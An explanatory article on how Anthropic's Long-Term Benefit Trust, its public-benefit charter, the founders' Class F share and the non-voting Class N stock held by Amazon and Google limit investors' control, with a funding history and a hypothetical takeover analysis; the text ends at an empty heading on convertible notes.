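# How Anthropic limits what its investors can decide

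## What investors usually control, and who put money into Anthropic

Anthropic is an American AI company that makes the Claude family of language models. Former OpenAI researchers founded it in 2021. Its shares began trading on the Nasdaq stock exchange on 19 November 2026, after an initial public offering (IPO) at $83 a share. Together with a private sale of stock to technology companies, the offering raised more than $107 billion, which WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) ranks as the largest in history.

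The company had already raised $141.1 billion by the end of June 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes that figure in his newsletter thezvi from Anthropic's prospectus, the document a company must publish before it sells shares to the public. Most of those who supplied the money have little or no say over what Anthropic does, and four arrangements account for most of this:

- The Long-Term Benefit Trust (the Trust), a body of trustees with no financial interest in the company, elects a majority of the directors.
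- Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a type of Delaware company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects, as well as stockholders' returns.
- Amazon and Google, its largest outside investors, hold stock without votes, under contractual ceilings on how much they may own.
- Since the listing, the founders have held a special share that carries just over half the votes on general stockholder matters.

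### What an investor in a private company normally gets

A company's charter, or certificate of incorporation, is the document that creates the company. It lists the kinds of shares the company may issue and the rights that go with each. Founders and employees usually hold common stock, which entitles them to whatever is left after the company has paid everyone else. Investors usually buy preferred stock, which carries extra rights and can be exchanged for common stock when that pays better.

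Venture investors bargain for extra rights because they cannot easily sell their shares. A shareholder in a listed company who dislikes its management can sell the same day, but a venture fund with a stake in a private company may have to wait ten years for a buyer, so it wants some influence in the meantime.

Votes for directors matter most because the board hires and dismisses the chief executive, approves large commitments and decides whether to issue more shares. An investor who leads a funding round often gets a board seat as well. In May 2023, the venture firm Spark Capital led Anthropic's Series C round, and Anthropic announced that Spark partner Yasmin Razavi was joining its board. A single seat lets its holder take part in board discussions and read board papers, but doesn't give them control of the board.

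Protective provisions let the preferred stockholders veto a short list of decisions even when they are a minority on the board. The list typically includes a sale of the company, a new class of shares that ranks ahead of theirs, and a change to the charter that harms them. Information rights entitle an investor to regular accounts and budgets, which a private company has no general duty to publish.

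The last item, the liquidation preference, concerns only money and sets who gets paid first if someone buys the company or it closes down. Suppose an investor pays $100 million for 10% of a company, with a preference of one times the purchase price. If the company sells for $400 million, the investor takes back the $100 million instead of a 10% share worth $40 million. If it sells for $5 billion, the investor converts to common stock and takes $500 million. According to Forge's *Anthropic stock*, a page from a marketplace for private-company shares, Anthropic's preferred stock had terms of this kind in every round from Series A to Series H. Anthropic's investors therefore got fairly standard financial terms, but their voting terms were unusual.

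A shareholder's voting power can be completely different from its economic stake. Suppose a company has 100 shares. An investor holds 30 with no votes, the founders hold 20 with one vote each, and other people hold 50 with one vote each. If the company sells for $1 billion, the investor receives $300 million and the founders receive $200 million. In an election, the founders cast 20 of the 70 votes (about 29%) and the investor casts none. If the founders then receive one more share that is worth nothing in a sale but carries 50.1% of all votes, their voting power rises to roughly 64% (50.1% plus 29% of the remaining 49.9%), while their share of the sale price stays at 20%.

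Some of Anthropic's investors first bought convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares at a price set by the loan's terms. The lender has no stockholder's vote until the exchange, but a rising share price can make the note worth many times the sum lent. In Forge's record of Series H, from May 2026, new investors paid $589.01 a share, but the round also includes about 93 million shares at $20.93. The most likely reason is that holders of old notes exchanged them then. Those shares cost $1.94 billion at the lower price and were worth about $55 billion at the higher one.

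### The money, from 2021 to the listing

The amounts in the table are as announced, except the figure for Google's October 2023 purchase, which comes from Forge. The valuations before 2025 are also from Forge, which estimates them from Anthropic's charter filings, because a company has to amend its charter whenever it creates a new series of preferred stock. Unless otherwise noted, valuations are "post-money", meaning they include the cash that investors have just put in.

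| Date | Round | Amount | Valuation | Main investors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2021 | Series A | $124m | $0.6bn | Jaan Tallinn, Dustin Moskovitz, Eric Schmidt |
| By Feb 2023 | Series B | $580m | $4.0bn | Sam Bankman-Fried, Caroline Ellison, Tallinn |
| May 2023 | Series C | $450m | $4.6bn | Spark Capital, Google, Salesforce Ventures |
| From 2023 | Amazon's instalments | about $8bn | varied | Amazon |
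| Oct 2023 | Series D, first part | $1.05bn | $14.6bn | Google |
| Mar 2025 | Series E | $3.5bn | $61.5bn | Lightspeed |
| Sept 2025 | Series F | $13bn | $183bn | ICONIQ, Fidelity, Lightspeed |
| Feb 2026 | Series G | $30bn | $380bn | GIC, Coatue |
| Apr 2026 | Amazon commitment | $5bn, up to $20bn more | $350bn before the new money | Amazon |
| Apr 2026 | Google commitment | $10bn, up to $30bn more | – | Google |
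| May 2026 | Series H | $65bn | $965bn | Altimeter, Dragoneer, Greenoaks, Sequoia |
| Nov 2026 | Listing and private placement | $107.3bn | $1.1tn, or $1.5tn fully diluted | The public; Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and others |

The first backers were mostly wealthy individuals. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led Series A, and in Anthropic (2021) the chief executive, Dario Amodei, told them to expect a concentration on research "in the immediate term". Sam Bankman-Fried, then head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, led Series B, at a time when Anthropic had a staff of about 40. (Forge puts that round at $982 million, well above the $580 million announced.)

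From 2023 the money came increasingly from strategic investors, which are also suppliers, customers or commercial partners. *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon put in about $8 billion in instalments. In late 2025 Microsoft committed $5 billion and Nvidia $10 billion. In April 2026 Amazon promised $5 billion at once and up to $20 billion more if it and Anthropic met certain commercial milestones. Google promised $10 billion that month, and up to $30 billion more on similar conditions.

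Many large financial funds have invested since 2025. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Raises $13B At $183B Valuation* (2025) lists the sovereign funds of Singapore and Qatar, BlackRock, Blackstone and a Canadian teachers' pension plan among the buyers in Series F. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO* gives reported totals for individual firms: about $6 billion from ICONIQ, $4.75 billion from Coatue, $4.5 billion from Singapore's GIC and $3 billion from Sequoia. Even so, the prospectus names only Amazon and Google as significant outside shareholders. The others each hold less than 5%. Altimeter reportedly put $2 billion into Series H, which buys about 0.2% of the company at a valuation of $965 billion. A fund with that share would have little say even under an ordinary Delaware charter, so part of the investors' weakness comes from their small stakes rather than from the Trust or special shares.

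Adding up the rows of the table would count some money twice. Series G included portions of the Microsoft and Nvidia commitments, according to The Daily Star's *Anthropic raises $30 billion, now valued at $380 billion*. Anthropic (2026) disclosed that Series H included $15 billion that large cloud companies had already committed, $5 billion of it from Amazon. The immediate parts of the two April promises total exactly $15 billion, so they are probably the same money. The prospectus total of $141.1 billion is safer to use in calculations.

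That total is about 1,140 times the $124 million Anthropic raised in its Series A five years earlier. In the listing, Anthropic sold about 956 million of the 980 million shares on offer, for about $79.4 billion, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Prices Record $81.3 Billion IPO at $83 a Share*. The seven co-founders sold the remaining 23.6 million and kept the proceeds, roughly $280 million each. With the $26 billion private placement, the company took in about $105.4 billion, three-quarters of everything it had raised before. This brings the running total to about $246.5 billion, nearly 2,000 times the Series A, or an average fourfold increase each year for five and a half years. The sum leaves out fees, anything Anthropic raised between July and the listing, and the underwriters' option to buy another 147 million shares.

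The two valuations in the last row differ because they count different sets of shares. About 13.2 billion shares existed after the offering, and at $83 each they were worth $1.1 trillion. A fully diluted count treats all options, stock awards and convertible securities as if they had already become shares. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic IPO Prices At $83, Raises A Record $107 Billion* (2026) shows that the press reached $1.5 trillion by adding 1.77 billion employee options, 1.07 billion stock awards that employees have yet to earn, and 2.05 billion shares reserved for grants that nobody has received. A fully diluted count doesn't usually include those reserved shares, and the list omits the notes Amazon has yet to convert.

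The $1.5 trillion figure, which is based on a diluted share count, is the closer comparison to the $965 billion Series H valuation. The Series H price was $58.90 a share, adjusted for a later stock split, which implies about 16.4 billion shares. That is more than existed even after the listing, so the Series H valuation must also have used a diluted count.

### Four views of the limits

People who have looked at these arrangements disagree about what they amount to, and most of the disagreement comes down to four views.

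The simplest view is that the limits on investors work. The Trust elects four of the seven directors, as The Tech Portal reported on the day of the listing. Amazon and Google together own 28.4% of the company but have no general vote, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter*. Members of the public who buy Class A stock, the ordinary shares with one vote each, cannot change the outcome of a stockholder vote or a director election "regardless of how they vote", according to the prospectus as quoted in Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*. If this view is right, investors cannot gain the power to redirect Anthropic, however much they invest. A record of decisions that harmed investors' interests and that investors could not reverse would support it.

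Stockholders can amend a charter, so a sceptic can accept all of this and still worry that the Trust lasted only as long as enough investors tolerated it. Their means of removing it would be an override vote, a stockholder vote that changes or ends the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. How serious this worry is depends on how large a majority the vote needed, whose shares counted towards it, and whether any realistic group of investors could have reached that majority. It also depends on the date. According to the reading of the prospectus in thezvi, only the founders and employees acting together can overrule the Trust since the listing, which is a different danger from a revolt of outside investors.

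Investors' votes may also matter less than their business ties to Anthropic. Amazon and Google supply much of the computing power that Anthropic runs on, and they sell Claude to their own cloud customers. Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) found that 47% of Anthropic's 2025 sales, about $2.16 billion, went through those two companies, which kept about 16 cents of each dollar. A supplier in that position could raise its fees, ration its chips or promote its own models without a board seat. Anthropic warned in the prospectus that its reliance on a few partners could lead to conflicts of interest and affect its access to computing power. Amazon and Google also have reason to keep Anthropic's business, because it has agreed to spend $111 billion with Google and $110 billion with Amazon, and neither would lightly put a customer of that size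 at risk. But Anthropic owes those sums whether or not it uses the capacity, which weakens its bargaining position.

The fourth view accepts that investors gave up control but focuses on who received it. Founder LLC, whose members are the seven co-founders, holds the Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the votes on general stockholder matters. Its members decide by majority, so four of them can direct that share. The founders' financial stake is far smaller than their voting power. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* puts each founder's holding at about 3.2% of the Class A stock after the listing. This view is compatible with the claim that the limits bind investors, since a rule can restrict one group and favour another. The disagreement is over whether the Trust's trustees can hold out against the founders in a serious dispute. If they can, the founders' share is one check among several,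 but otherwise the limits mainly protect the founders' judgment.

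## The case that the Trust and the charter keep control from investors

Directors of an ordinary Delaware company have good reason to put stockholders first, because stockholders elect and remove them, only stockholders can sue them for failing in their duties, and companies often pay them in shares. In its 2023 announcement of the Trust, Anthropic argued that these pressures work less well the more a company affects people who have no dealings with it. Customers, workers and suppliers can bargain for better prices or terms, but the general public has no contract with the company through which to charge for harms or pay for benefits, which economists call externalities. Anthropic expected AI's externalities to be exceptionally large, and doubted that a board answerable only to stockholders would give them enough weight.

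Anthropic was already a public benefit corporation, so its directors could lawfully consider the public's interests. But stockholders could still dismiss those directors. Anthropic created the Trust to address this, and described it as "a different kind of stockholder", one that votes for directors but has no money at stake.

In October 2023, Morley, Berger and Simmerman, the lawyers who designed the Trust, made their case for it in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, on Harvard Law School's corporate governance forum. The article describes several internal rules that Anthropic's announcement had left out. It is an advocate's account, because they wrote as the company's outside counsel, and Berger and Simmerman's firm, Wilson Sonsini, also advised Anthropic on its IPO. Although the article supports the view that the Trust and the charter keep control from investors, the lawyers promised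 only to commit the company to safety while it earned those investors a profit.

### How the Trust works

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a purpose trust, a form Delaware law allows, in which the trustees pursue a stated aim. Its aim matches the company's own, which is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. Unlike most trusts, it does not exist for particular people, such as someone's children, who could go to court if the trustees mismanaged the property.

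According to Morley and colleagues, the trust agreement gives the right to hold the trustees to that aim to the company and to groups of stockholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough. They did not specify the size or the period, and they mentioned no similar right for the public. The trustees must also ensure that Anthropic considers its stockholders' financial interests, so investors could argue in court that trustees who ignored those interests altogether had broken the terms of the Trust.

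The Trust has five seats for voting trustees. (A Delaware trust company fills a separate administrative post, which exists mainly to keep the Trust under Delaware law.) Anthropic's board picked the first five after a year-long search:

- Neil Buddy Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, who became chair
- Jason Matheny of the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute
- Kanika Bahl of Evidence Action, a global health charity
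- Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center
- Zach Robinson of Effective Ventures US, a charity

Trustees serve for one year at a time and elect their own successors, much as the board of a non-profit hospital does. They hold no Anthropic shares, and the company pays them only for their time. Before they appoint a new trustee, they must consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive and consider their views, though they don't have to follow them. Outside investors have no vote at any stage of choosing trustees. Anthropic's management has more influence, since the company's board chose the first trustees and its leaders are consulted on every new one.

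The Trust's main power comes from its Class T stock, which Anthropic created when it closed the Series C round in May 2023. The Trust now holds a single share, according to Financial Express. The trustees use it to elect and remove the Class T directors. They cannot dismiss the chief executive themselves, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. They would have to persuade the board to do it, or replace enough directors to get a board that would.

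Suppose the trustees believe Anthropic is about to release a model without testing it properly for catastrophic risks. The charter entitles them to advance notice of certain board actions that could materially change the business or its organisation. Neither Anthropic nor the designers listed those actions in 2023, so it is unclear whether they include a model release. The trustees can also ask the company for any information they reasonably need, though Anthropic may refuse to protect confidential customer data, for example, or where the effort would plainly outweigh the benefit. The trustees can then advise the board against the release. If the directors go ahead, the trustees can remove the ones they elected and choose others. But the new directors would owe their duties to the company and its stockholders, and could not simply take the trustees' orders.

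That procedure could easily take longer than a product launch, so it suits a long-running disagreement about the company's direction better than an argument over one release. This is roughly what Anthropic intended. When it announced the Trust, Anthropic said the Trust would stay out of day-to-day decisions and ordinary commercial strategy and focus on extreme events and long-range issues.

Anthropic's IPO filing describes a rule that makes it harder to weaken the Trust's power by adding board seats and giving them to other people. According to the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the Class T directors will form a majority of all authorised seats on the board, including vacant ones. If Anthropic enlarged the board, it would have to give the Trust enough of the new seats to keep that majority.

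### The promised schedule and what happened

Anthropic's Series A documents of 2021 already provided for a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" that would elect its first director in 2023. Over the next two years, the company redesigned the committee as the Trust. Under the 2023 version, the Trust would elect one of five directors at first, then two, then three. Each step would come after a set time or once Anthropic had raised a set amount of money. Anthropic didn't publish the intermediate dates or the sums, but it promised that the Trust would elect a majority within four years, which means by about May 2027.

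| Date | Director elected by the Trust | Trust-elected share of sitting directors |
|---|---|---|
| 29 May 2024 | Jay Kreps, chief executive of Confluent, a data software company | 1 of 4 |
| 28 May 2025 | Reed Hastings, co-founder of Netflix | 2 of 5 |
| Between those of Hastings and Narasimhan | Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official | 3 of 6 |
| 14 April 2026 | Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis | 4 of 7 |

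Plushcap's *Jay Kreps appointed to Board of Directors* (2024), a summary of Anthropic's announcement, gives the date for Kreps, and Investing.com's *Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings joins Anthropic's board of directors* (2025) gives the date for Hastings. When Narasimhan joined, Anthropic announced that Trust-appointed directors now made up a majority, and Buntz's *Anthropic's oversight trust just hit majority control* (2026) gives the day. The table includes Liddell because the Trust could only have had a majority of the seven directors if he was one of its four. The other three are Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela Amodei, who is Anthropic's president, and Yasmin Razavi of Spark Capital.

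Early critics complained that the Trust was slow to gain power and that outsiders could not check its progress. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that Anthropic had not published the details or shown that the Trust could do anything stockholders disliked. When the Trust had one of the five board seats, The Information reported that the Trust would get three seats at an "unspecified future date".

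The complaint about secrecy was fair, but the one about delay is only partly right. Anthropic was about 13 months early for the one deadline that outsiders could check. The first director was late, since the 2021 plan called for one in 2023 and Kreps joined in May 2024. The steps in between are harder to judge. When Anthropic set the fundraising milestones, it had announced only about $1.15 billion of funding across its first three rounds. Amazon's instalments alone later came to about $8 billion, so the Trust quite likely had the right to elect a third director well before it did. If so, that delay happened because the trustees were slow to use a power they already had, not because the company withheld it.

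The delay also did little for investors. For a year after Kreps joined, until Hastings did, the directors were the two Amodeis, Razavi and Kreps. A fifth director, Luke Muehlhauser of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, had stepped down just before that year began. Investors held one of the four seats and the founders held two, so if anyone gained from the delay, it was the founders.

When Anthropic created the Class T stock, it also made a concession to investors by creating a board seat that Series C and later investors would elect. Razavi joined the board with the Series C round, so she presumably took that seat. Since the listing, those investors no longer have a seat of their own to fill. Stockholders in general now elect every director outside the Trust's group, and the founders' Class F share carries 50.1% of that vote.

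The board grew from five seats to seven as the Trust gained its majority, which let the Trust elect four directors without anyone having to leave. On a five-seat board, a third Trust-elected director would have had to replace Razavi or one of the Amodeis. Directors chosen by the trustees now also hold some of the board's more important posts. KSL reported from the filing that Narasimhan and Liddell make up the board's safety and risk committee, and that Hastings is the lead independent director.

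The Trust has been short of trustees. Bahl and Robinson left in January 2026, when Anthropic (2026) announced the appointment of Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court. Reuters reported that Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, became a trustee on 9 July, joining Shah, Cuéllar and Richard Fontaine, who runs a national-security think tank. That filled four of the five seats, and Shah was the only original trustee left. It also suggests that the Trust had only three members in April, when it elected Narasimhan and gained its majority, which is a small group to choose most of the board of a company worth about a trillion dollars.

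The trustees' technical expertise is another weak point. The filing describes trustees who know about AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. When Anthropic announced Bernanke's appointment, it described the four trustees' experience as global health, national security, law, policy and economics. Cuéllar had helped lead California's working group on frontier AI models, but Christiano, the only AI alignment researcher among the first five trustees, had left, and nobody with a similar background had replaced him. The trustees may therefore depend heavily on Anthropic's own staff when deciding whether the board is neglecting a technical danger.

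Neither an empty seat nor a badly informed trustee gives investors, or anyone else outside the company, a vote. On the narrow question of who elects most of the directors, Anthropic kept its promise, and its investors knew about that promise. Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion by the end of June 2026. Excluding the $65 billion Series H, roughly $76 billion of that came in before the Trust had its majority, almost all of it after Anthropic had announced that the Trust would get one.

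### What the public-benefit charter requires

The Trust chooses most of the directors, and the law on public benefit corporations governs what they may do once elected. Section 365 of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter requires the board to balance stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the public benefit named in the charter. A board that openly considered only the share price would therefore break the law. But the section does not specify how much weight each interest gets, so a board can side with stockholders nearly always, or only rarely, and still claim to have balanced the three.

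The same section protects directors whose balancing someone dislikes. A court must treat a director as having met their duties to the company and its stockholders if the decision passes three tests:

- The director was informed.
- The director was disinterested, meaning they had no personal stake that conflicted with the decision. Owning the company's stock doesn't normally count as such a conflict.
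- The decision was not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve".

Directors who fail to balance competing interests also have some protection from damages. Many companies' charters excuse directors from damages unless they acted disloyally or in bad faith. Under section 365, a failure to balance doesn't count as either for this purpose if there was no conflict of interest and the charter doesn't say otherwise.

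Only stockholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty, and section 367 requires them to hold a minimum stake, alone or together. The minimum is 2% of the outstanding shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. Before Anthropic listed, 2% of the company was worth about $19 billion at the Series H valuation, so few investors could have met the test alone. Since the listing, about 24,100 shares at $83 each are enough. The section refers to outstanding shares and does not mention votes, so Amazon and Google could presumably use their non-voting stock to qualify.

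The lower threshold makes it easier for investors to sue, but it gives them little power over the board. A stockholder who thinks the board gave up too much profit, or too much safety, still has to get past the three tests in section 365. The people the charter is supposed to help can't bring this kind of suit unless they buy shares, because directors owe them no duty under the statute. Someone injured by an Anthropic product could still sue the company under other laws.

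The reporting requirement is also light. At least every two years, the company must send its stockholders a statement on how well it has promoted its public benefit. The board sets the objectives and the standards for measuring them. CNA's *What is a public benefit corporation, the Anthropic legal structure?* notes that no law requires an independent audit. The company doesn't have to publish the statement unless its charter or bylaws require it.

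Stockholders can also vote to drop the public-benefit form. Delaware once required approval from holders of two-thirds of the shares, so holders of slightly more than a third could block an exit. The state repealed that rule on 16 July 2020, as Potter Anderson's *Delaware Makes it Easier for Corporations to Become Public Benefit Corporations* (2020) explains. Legislators wanted to make the form easier to adopt. The threshold for either adopting or dropping it fell to a majority of the outstanding shares, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Sullivan & Cromwell Discusses Amendments to Delaware's General Corporation Law* (2020).

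Anthropic's founders set up the company in 2021, so the two-thirds rule never protected it. Unless its charter sets a higher voting threshold than the statute, Anthropic's public-benefit status depends on the board and the founders, not on outside investors. The board has to propose a change to the charter before stockholders can vote on it, and the Trust elects most of the board. The founders' share would then decide the vote.

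### A takeover bid at a 40% premium

Suppose a large technology company offers $116.20 in cash for every Anthropic share, 40% more than the listing price of $83. With roughly 13.2 billion shares outstanding after the offering, the bid is worth about $1.53 trillion, or $438 billion more than the shares' value at the listing price. The bidder intends to release models faster and cut safety testing. Another company agrees to keep the testing in place but offers only $103.75 a share, a 25% premium, which makes its bid worth about $164 billion less.

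The directors of an ordinary Delaware company could refuse both bids. They don't have to sell to whoever offers a premium, and they can decide that the company's own plans will be worth more in the long run. They could also consider safety, but only for how it affects stockholders financially. For example, they might argue that an accident after the testing cuts would ruin the business.

Once the directors decided to sell control for cash, they would have much less freedom. Under the *Revlon* rule, named after a 1986 case, they would have to seek the best value reasonably available for stockholders, and a court would look closely at how they ran the sale. They could accept a lower bid if they thought the higher one would fall through, but not because they preferred the lower bidder's approach to safety.

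Anthropic's directors could accept either offer. They could also refuse both, even while admitting that stockholders would probably never get $116.20 any other way. They would have to inform themselves about the stockholders' financial interests, the people affected and the public benefit, and would be wise to record how they weighed the three. They would also have to exclude any director with a conflict, such as one whom the bidder had promised a job.

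Until July 2026, no court had ruled on how the sale of a public benefit corporation should work, so this would have been mostly guesswork. The first decision, *Drakes Landing*, concerned MPower Financing, which lends to international students. According to Gibson Dunn's *Delaware Court of Chancery Holds That Statutory Safe Harbor Protects PBC Directors* (2026), MPower was short of cash in early 2025 and one day from a deadline its lenders had set. Two funds that already held about a quarter of its common stock offered $20 million in new financing. In return, they wanted the right to convert about $109 million of debt into shares, eventually at $2.25 each, compared with the $15.50 investors had paid in 2021. Full conversion would give the funds about 85% of the company.

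A committee of independent directors looked for alternatives and then approved a deal with the funds. Holders of more than half the stock had objected and asked for a vote, but the company never held one. Stockholders with about 30% sued, and the court dismissed the case. It held that directors of a public benefit corporation can't have a duty to consider only the sale price, because the statute requires them to balance it against other interests. It also found that the plaintiffs hadn't shown that the committee was uninformed. They had criticized its search for a better financial offer but made no specific complaint about how it considered the public benefit or the other people affected.

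Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco, in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*, concluded that informed and disinterested boards should have "significant protection and flexibility". Simmerman helped design the Trust, and the decision suits her argument. But it is limited because the court ruled on the complaint alone, before any trial, and the plaintiffs had conceded that the committee was independent and had not been grossly negligent. Gibson Dunn adds that a higher court may review the decision. The judge also left open whether courts should examine the sale of a public benefit corporation more strictly, by asking whether the directors' balancing of interests was reasonable.

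At most companies, a determined bidder could still succeed after losing in court, because disappointed stockholders could elect new directors at the next annual meeting, and the new board could accept the offer. Public-benefit status would not prevent this, and would even protect the new directors when they sold. At Anthropic, the Trust fills four of the seven seats, so a bidder could buy every Class A share and still face a majority that it could not remove. The case for Anthropic's design is strongest when the Trust works together with the charter, which protects directors from lawsuits. In an ordinary company, the directors the Trust elected would have to seek the best price as soon as they agreed to sell control.

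Neither the Trust nor the charter obliges the board to resist investors. In the MPower case, the law on public benefit corporations protected directors who gave two investors a path to control despite the objections of most stockholders. The law protected the directors' freedom to make that choice, and Anthropic's board would have the same freedom. CNA reports that Anthropic warned investors its board may not resolve conflicts in their favour, but the statute doesn't stop the board from siding with them every time.

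Anthropic's charter could be stricter. OpenAI's main company is also a Delaware public benefit corporation, and its certificate of incorporation requires directors to consider only the mission, not stockholders' interests, on questions of safety and security. Anthropic's directors must weigh stockholders' interests on those questions too. If they accepted the $116.20 after a careful and disinterested process, they would be about as safe from a lawsuit as if they had rejected it. The trustees could replace them for accepting it, but only before the sale closed.

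## Whether the limits on Google's and Amazon's stakes held as the sums grew

The ban on votes for Amazon and Google and the caps on their ownership do not depend on the Trust. Both companies started with investments of a few billion dollars at most. By the listing, Amazon had put in about $13 billion and Google more than $23 billion, and their combined stock was worth a little over $300 billion at $83 a share. The ban on voting held as the investments grew. The caps probably did too, although they did little to limit how much money the two companies stood to make.

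### Stock without votes before the listing

Anthropic seems to have first sold non-voting stock to a large investor in 2022, when Sam Bankman-Fried led its Series B round. Dario Amodei has since said that he gave Bankman-Fried non-voting shares and kept him off the board because he had seen enough warning signs. Bankman-Fried's exchange, FTX, went bankrupt that November. Its administrators controlled the Anthropic stake, without any votes, until they sold it in 2024 to raise money for FTX's creditors.

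Google's terms became public in March 2025, when the New York Times obtained documents from the antitrust case over Google's search business, according to Clubic's *Google et Amazon vont détenir près d'un tiers d'Anthropic*. The documents put Google's stake at about 14%, with a contractual ceiling of 15%. Google had no votes, no board seat and no right to send an observer to board meetings. Press reports had been quite inaccurate about the size of the stake, and NBC Los Angeles' *Amazon-backed AI firm Anthropic valued at $61.5 billion after latest round* still gave it as 10% that same month.

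Google had invested more than $3 billion by then. It had also agreed in 2023 to lend another $750 million in September 2025 through a convertible note. At Anthropic's valuation in March 2025, $750 million of stock would have been about 1.2% of the company, roughly enough to take Google past its ceiling. With a note, Google could provide the money without owning any more stock until the note converted.

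Google's percentage later fell even though it invested far more, presumably because Anthropic had issued so many shares to other investors. Asianet Newsable reports that Google held about 12.6% shortly before the listing. The 15% ceiling allowed a holding worth about $9 billion in March 2025 and about $165 billion at the listing price.

Outsiders knew less about Amazon. In late 2024 Anthropic confirmed that Amazon was a minority investor without a board seat, according to NBC Los Angeles. But as late as June 2026, Nolan found that Amazon had not disclosed its percentage or the terms on which its notes converted. Investors had to estimate the stake from the values in Amazon's own accounts:

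- A filing from April 2026 listed $42.2 billion of notes and $32 billion of non-voting preferred stock. Together they came to 19.5% of the $380 billion valuation that Amazon had used to price them.
- INDmoney, a broker's blog, reports $97.9 billion of notes and $92.5 billion of non-voting preferred stock from the June filing. That was 19.7% of the Series H valuation of $965 billion.

INDmoney warned that "nearly 20%" was an implied estimate of Amazon's economic interest, and Nolan cited estimates in the mid-to-high teens. All of these estimates combined stock that Amazon already owned with stock it could obtain later by converting notes. Anthropic separated the two in an amendment to its prospectus on 17 November 2026, two days before its shares began trading.

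### What Class N stock allows

At the listing, Amazon and Google took their stock as Class N, the non-voting class that Anthropic issues mainly to strategic business partners. These were the projections in the November amendment:

| | Amazon | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Class N shares | 1.92bn | 1.79bn |
| Share of all Anthropic stock | 14.7% | 13.7% |
| Share of Class N | 33.9% | 31.6% |
| Ownership cap | 12% | 14.99% |
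| Share of all stock if it converted every note | 23.8% | – |

The first three rows assume a price of $74 a share. Anthropic then sold more shares than planned, and at a higher price, so the final stakes were probably closer to 14.5% and 13.5%.

A Class N share has the same economic rights as a Class A share. If Anthropic paid a dividend of $1 a share, Amazon would receive $1.92 billion, and a member of the public with 100 Class A shares would receive $100. If someone bought the whole company, both would get the same price per share.

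The table also implies that about 43% of Anthropic's stock is Class N, which has no vote. Amazon's shares are 14.7% of the company and 33.9% of Class N, and dividing the first figure by the second gives Class N's share of the company. Google's figures give the same result. The remaining 57%, about 7.4 billion shares, is Class A. Each Class A share therefore has about three-quarters more weight in ordinary votes than it would if Class N could vote too.

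Anthropic sold more Class N stock, which carries no ordinary votes, in the $26 billion private placement at its listing. The seven buyers were Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, AMD, Broadcom, Micron and TSMC Partners, an affiliate of the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, according to Infobae. Amazon did not take part. Google and Nvidia each took $10 billion, and the other five took the remaining $6 billion. The sale depended on the IPO going ahead, and the buyers paid the IPO price. The placement brought in about a quarter of the new money Anthropic raised at the listing.

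Amazon and Google together own only about two-thirds of Class N. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, some of the rest went to the other placement buyers, and a charitable vehicle called the Public Benefit Fund holds some too. Holding Class N keeps the fund from voting as well.

#### When Class N holders still get a vote

Anthropic gives Class N no vote "except as otherwise required by law". The main exception is section 242(b)(2) of Delaware's corporation law, which lets the holders of a class vote separately on a charter amendment that would change the par value of their shares (a nominal value set in the charter) or alter the class's powers, preferences or special rights to its disadvantage. They can also vote separately on a change to the number of shares the class may contain, unless the charter removes that right.

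If Anthropic's board proposed an amendment to pay Class N half the dividend that Class A receives, the amendment would need approval from holders of a majority of the Class N shares, as well as the general stockholder vote. Amazon and Google own a combined 65.5% of Class N, so they could block the amendment together, but neither could block it alone if every other Class N holder voted in favour.

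Delaware's courts have read the right to a class vote narrowly. In 2024 the state's Supreme Court ruled against holders of non-voting stock in Fox and Snap, who had wanted a class vote on amendments that shielded company officers from some lawsuits. They argued that the amendments took away their power to sue, but the court held that the law protects rights specific to a class of stock, and the right to sue belonged to stockholders generally. Amazon and Google can therefore use a class vote to defend the terms of Class N, but not to choose directors or overrule the board on a model release.

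#### What happens when Amazon or Google sells

Class N shares generally turn into Class A shares, which carry one vote each, when the holder sells them to an unaffiliated buyer. If Amazon sold its shares to an independent pension fund, for example, the fund would be able to vote them. Amazon could not gain votes by moving the shares to a subsidiary.

If one such buyer took all of Amazon's 1.92 billion shares, it would own about a fifth of the enlarged Class A but have about 10% of the general vote, because of the founders' special share. The buyer might be friendly to Amazon without being an affiliate, but even with a block that large, it could not outvote the founders or elect the Trust's directors. Neither Google nor Amazon sold shares in the IPO, and Asianet Newsable reports that Amazon must hold its stock for between six months and a year.

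The conversion rule helps explain why a large company would accept non-voting stock. Amazon gives up influence while it owns the shares, but the restriction doesn't have to pass to a buyer, so Amazon shouldn't have to sell at a discount. Google and Amazon also had cloud contracts with Anthropic, and non-voting stakes were easier to defend to the competition regulators who looked into both investments.

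The limit on votes has held. Google had no votes in 2025, when it owned 14% of the company, Amazon's preferred stock had none in 2026, and both companies' holdings moved into Class N at the listing. In a company with one vote for every share, their combined 28.4% stake would have made them a bloc that management could not easily ignore. The restriction has mattered less since the listing, because the founders would outvote Amazon and Google even if Class N shares had one vote each. The two companies would then have only about 14% of the general vote between them.

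### How the convertible notes work

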